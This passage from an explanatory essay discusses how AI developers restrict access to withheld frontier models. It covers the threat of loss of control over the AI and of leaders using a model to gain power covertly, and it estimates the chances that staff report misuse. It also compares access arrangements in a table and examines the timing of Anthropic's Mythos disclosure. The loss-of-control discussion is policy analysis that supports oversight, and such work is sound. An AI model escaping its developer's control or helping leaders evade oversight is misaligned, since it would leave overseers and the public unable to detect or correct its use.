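Narrow access protects a model from most of the company's staff, but not from the people who control access. A few executives with exclusive access to a very capable model could use it for purposes their colleagues or the public would never accept, and restricting access further would leave fewer people to notice.

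Stix and colleagues describe two main threats from internal use. One is loss of control over the AI itself. The other is that a company could accumulate power without anyone outside detecting or restraining it. They suggest that rapid AI improvement out of public view could make this possible, and that it could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly. They present this as a scenario, and nothing in the public record shows leaders at Anthropic or OpenAI misusing a withheld model in this way, though Daily Sabah reports that some employees fear executives will put profits before safety.

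A larger group raises the risk of theft, but by the same arithmetic it also raises the chance that someone will object to misuse. Suppose that each person who sees serious misuse has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With ten people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. With 300, it is over 99.9%. These numbers are also invented, and they overstate the small group's chance, because leaders who want to hide something will choose people who are unlikely to talk. If each of the ten had only a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would drop to about 10%.

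A witness can learn what the model is doing from logs, without being able to prompt the model or copy it, so a company doesn't need to give 300 people access to the weights for them to monitor its executives. A small oversight team with permission to read the records of all internal use, including the executives' own, would add little to the risk of weight theft. The team would need to report to someone the executives couldn't overrule.

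Stix and colleagues' recommendations follow this pattern. They want to limit access according to need and possibly security clearance, which on its own would leave fewer witnesses. But they combine these limits with an oversight board and a separate team to supervise internal use, and they want companies to share critical safety information with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. A company that adopted only the limits would be better protected against theft but less protected against misuse by its own leadership.

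Government agencies are imperfect overseers if officials themselves might want private use of the model. In *AI 2027*, a few senior officials know what is going on. Oversight by several bodies with different interests is harder to capture, but it gives spies more targets.

### The arrangements compared

The table compares the four ways of holding a model back, and includes public release because some people would prefer it. The entries are judgements based on the cases and arguments so far, and the ranking in the exposure column could change depending on how good security is.

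| Arrangement | Exposure to theft | Learning | Research speed | Outside visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage | Lowest | Existing records only | No gain | None, unless the developer reports on the model |
| Restricted study | Low, but higher if testers handle the weights | Good for dangers that testers think to look for, poor for rare behaviour | Little gain | Some, if outside testers take part and can publish |
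| General internal use | Higher, especially to unauthorised use | Best for rare behaviour in the company's own work, if it monitors that work | Large gain for the developer | Little before the developer reports or announces the model |
| Partner access | Higher again, through partners' logins | Adds the partners' tasks | Developer's gain continues | Partners see the model, within the terms they accept |
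| Public release | Most routes for outsiders, but less reason to steal a login | Widest range of users and tasks | Rivals may gain too | Greatest, though filters hide some abilities |

When a developer moves from restricted study to general internal use, it learns much more and does research much faster, but outsiders gain almost no visibility. That helps explain why companies like this arrangement and why outsiders distrust it. The last row also differs from the proposal to release a model first, under which the developer's own research teams would have to wait until the public had it.

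*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that partner access, an apparent compromise between secrecy and release, probably misses most of the benefits of release. Partners who may use a model only to secure their own software learn a lot about its hacking ability but little about how well it does AI research. Business Today mentions another compromise under consideration, in which companies would offer advanced models through business, scientific and mathematical applications without releasing the models' full capabilities. More people would see what the models can do in those fields, while companies could still restrict their use for AI research.

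A developer can also let outsiders see more without letting many more people use the model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. It says explicitly that these steps don't require making models like Mythos widely available. AI Frontiers proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models before release, start testing them earlier. Both proposals could accompany restricted study or general internal use, and they would give access to only a few more people, far fewer than a product launch would.

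Disclosure helps only if it comes early enough. Anthropic published its risk update on Mythos Preview only when it announced the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company's policy probably required it to publish sooner, because it had already given a few outside customers access through a research programme, which may count as public deployment. The post finds it less clear whether Anthropic also missed a 30-day deadline for internal deployment, which depends on how the policy is read. Staff had the model for 42 days before the update appeared, so a strict 30-day rule would have given outsiders the information 12 days earlier.
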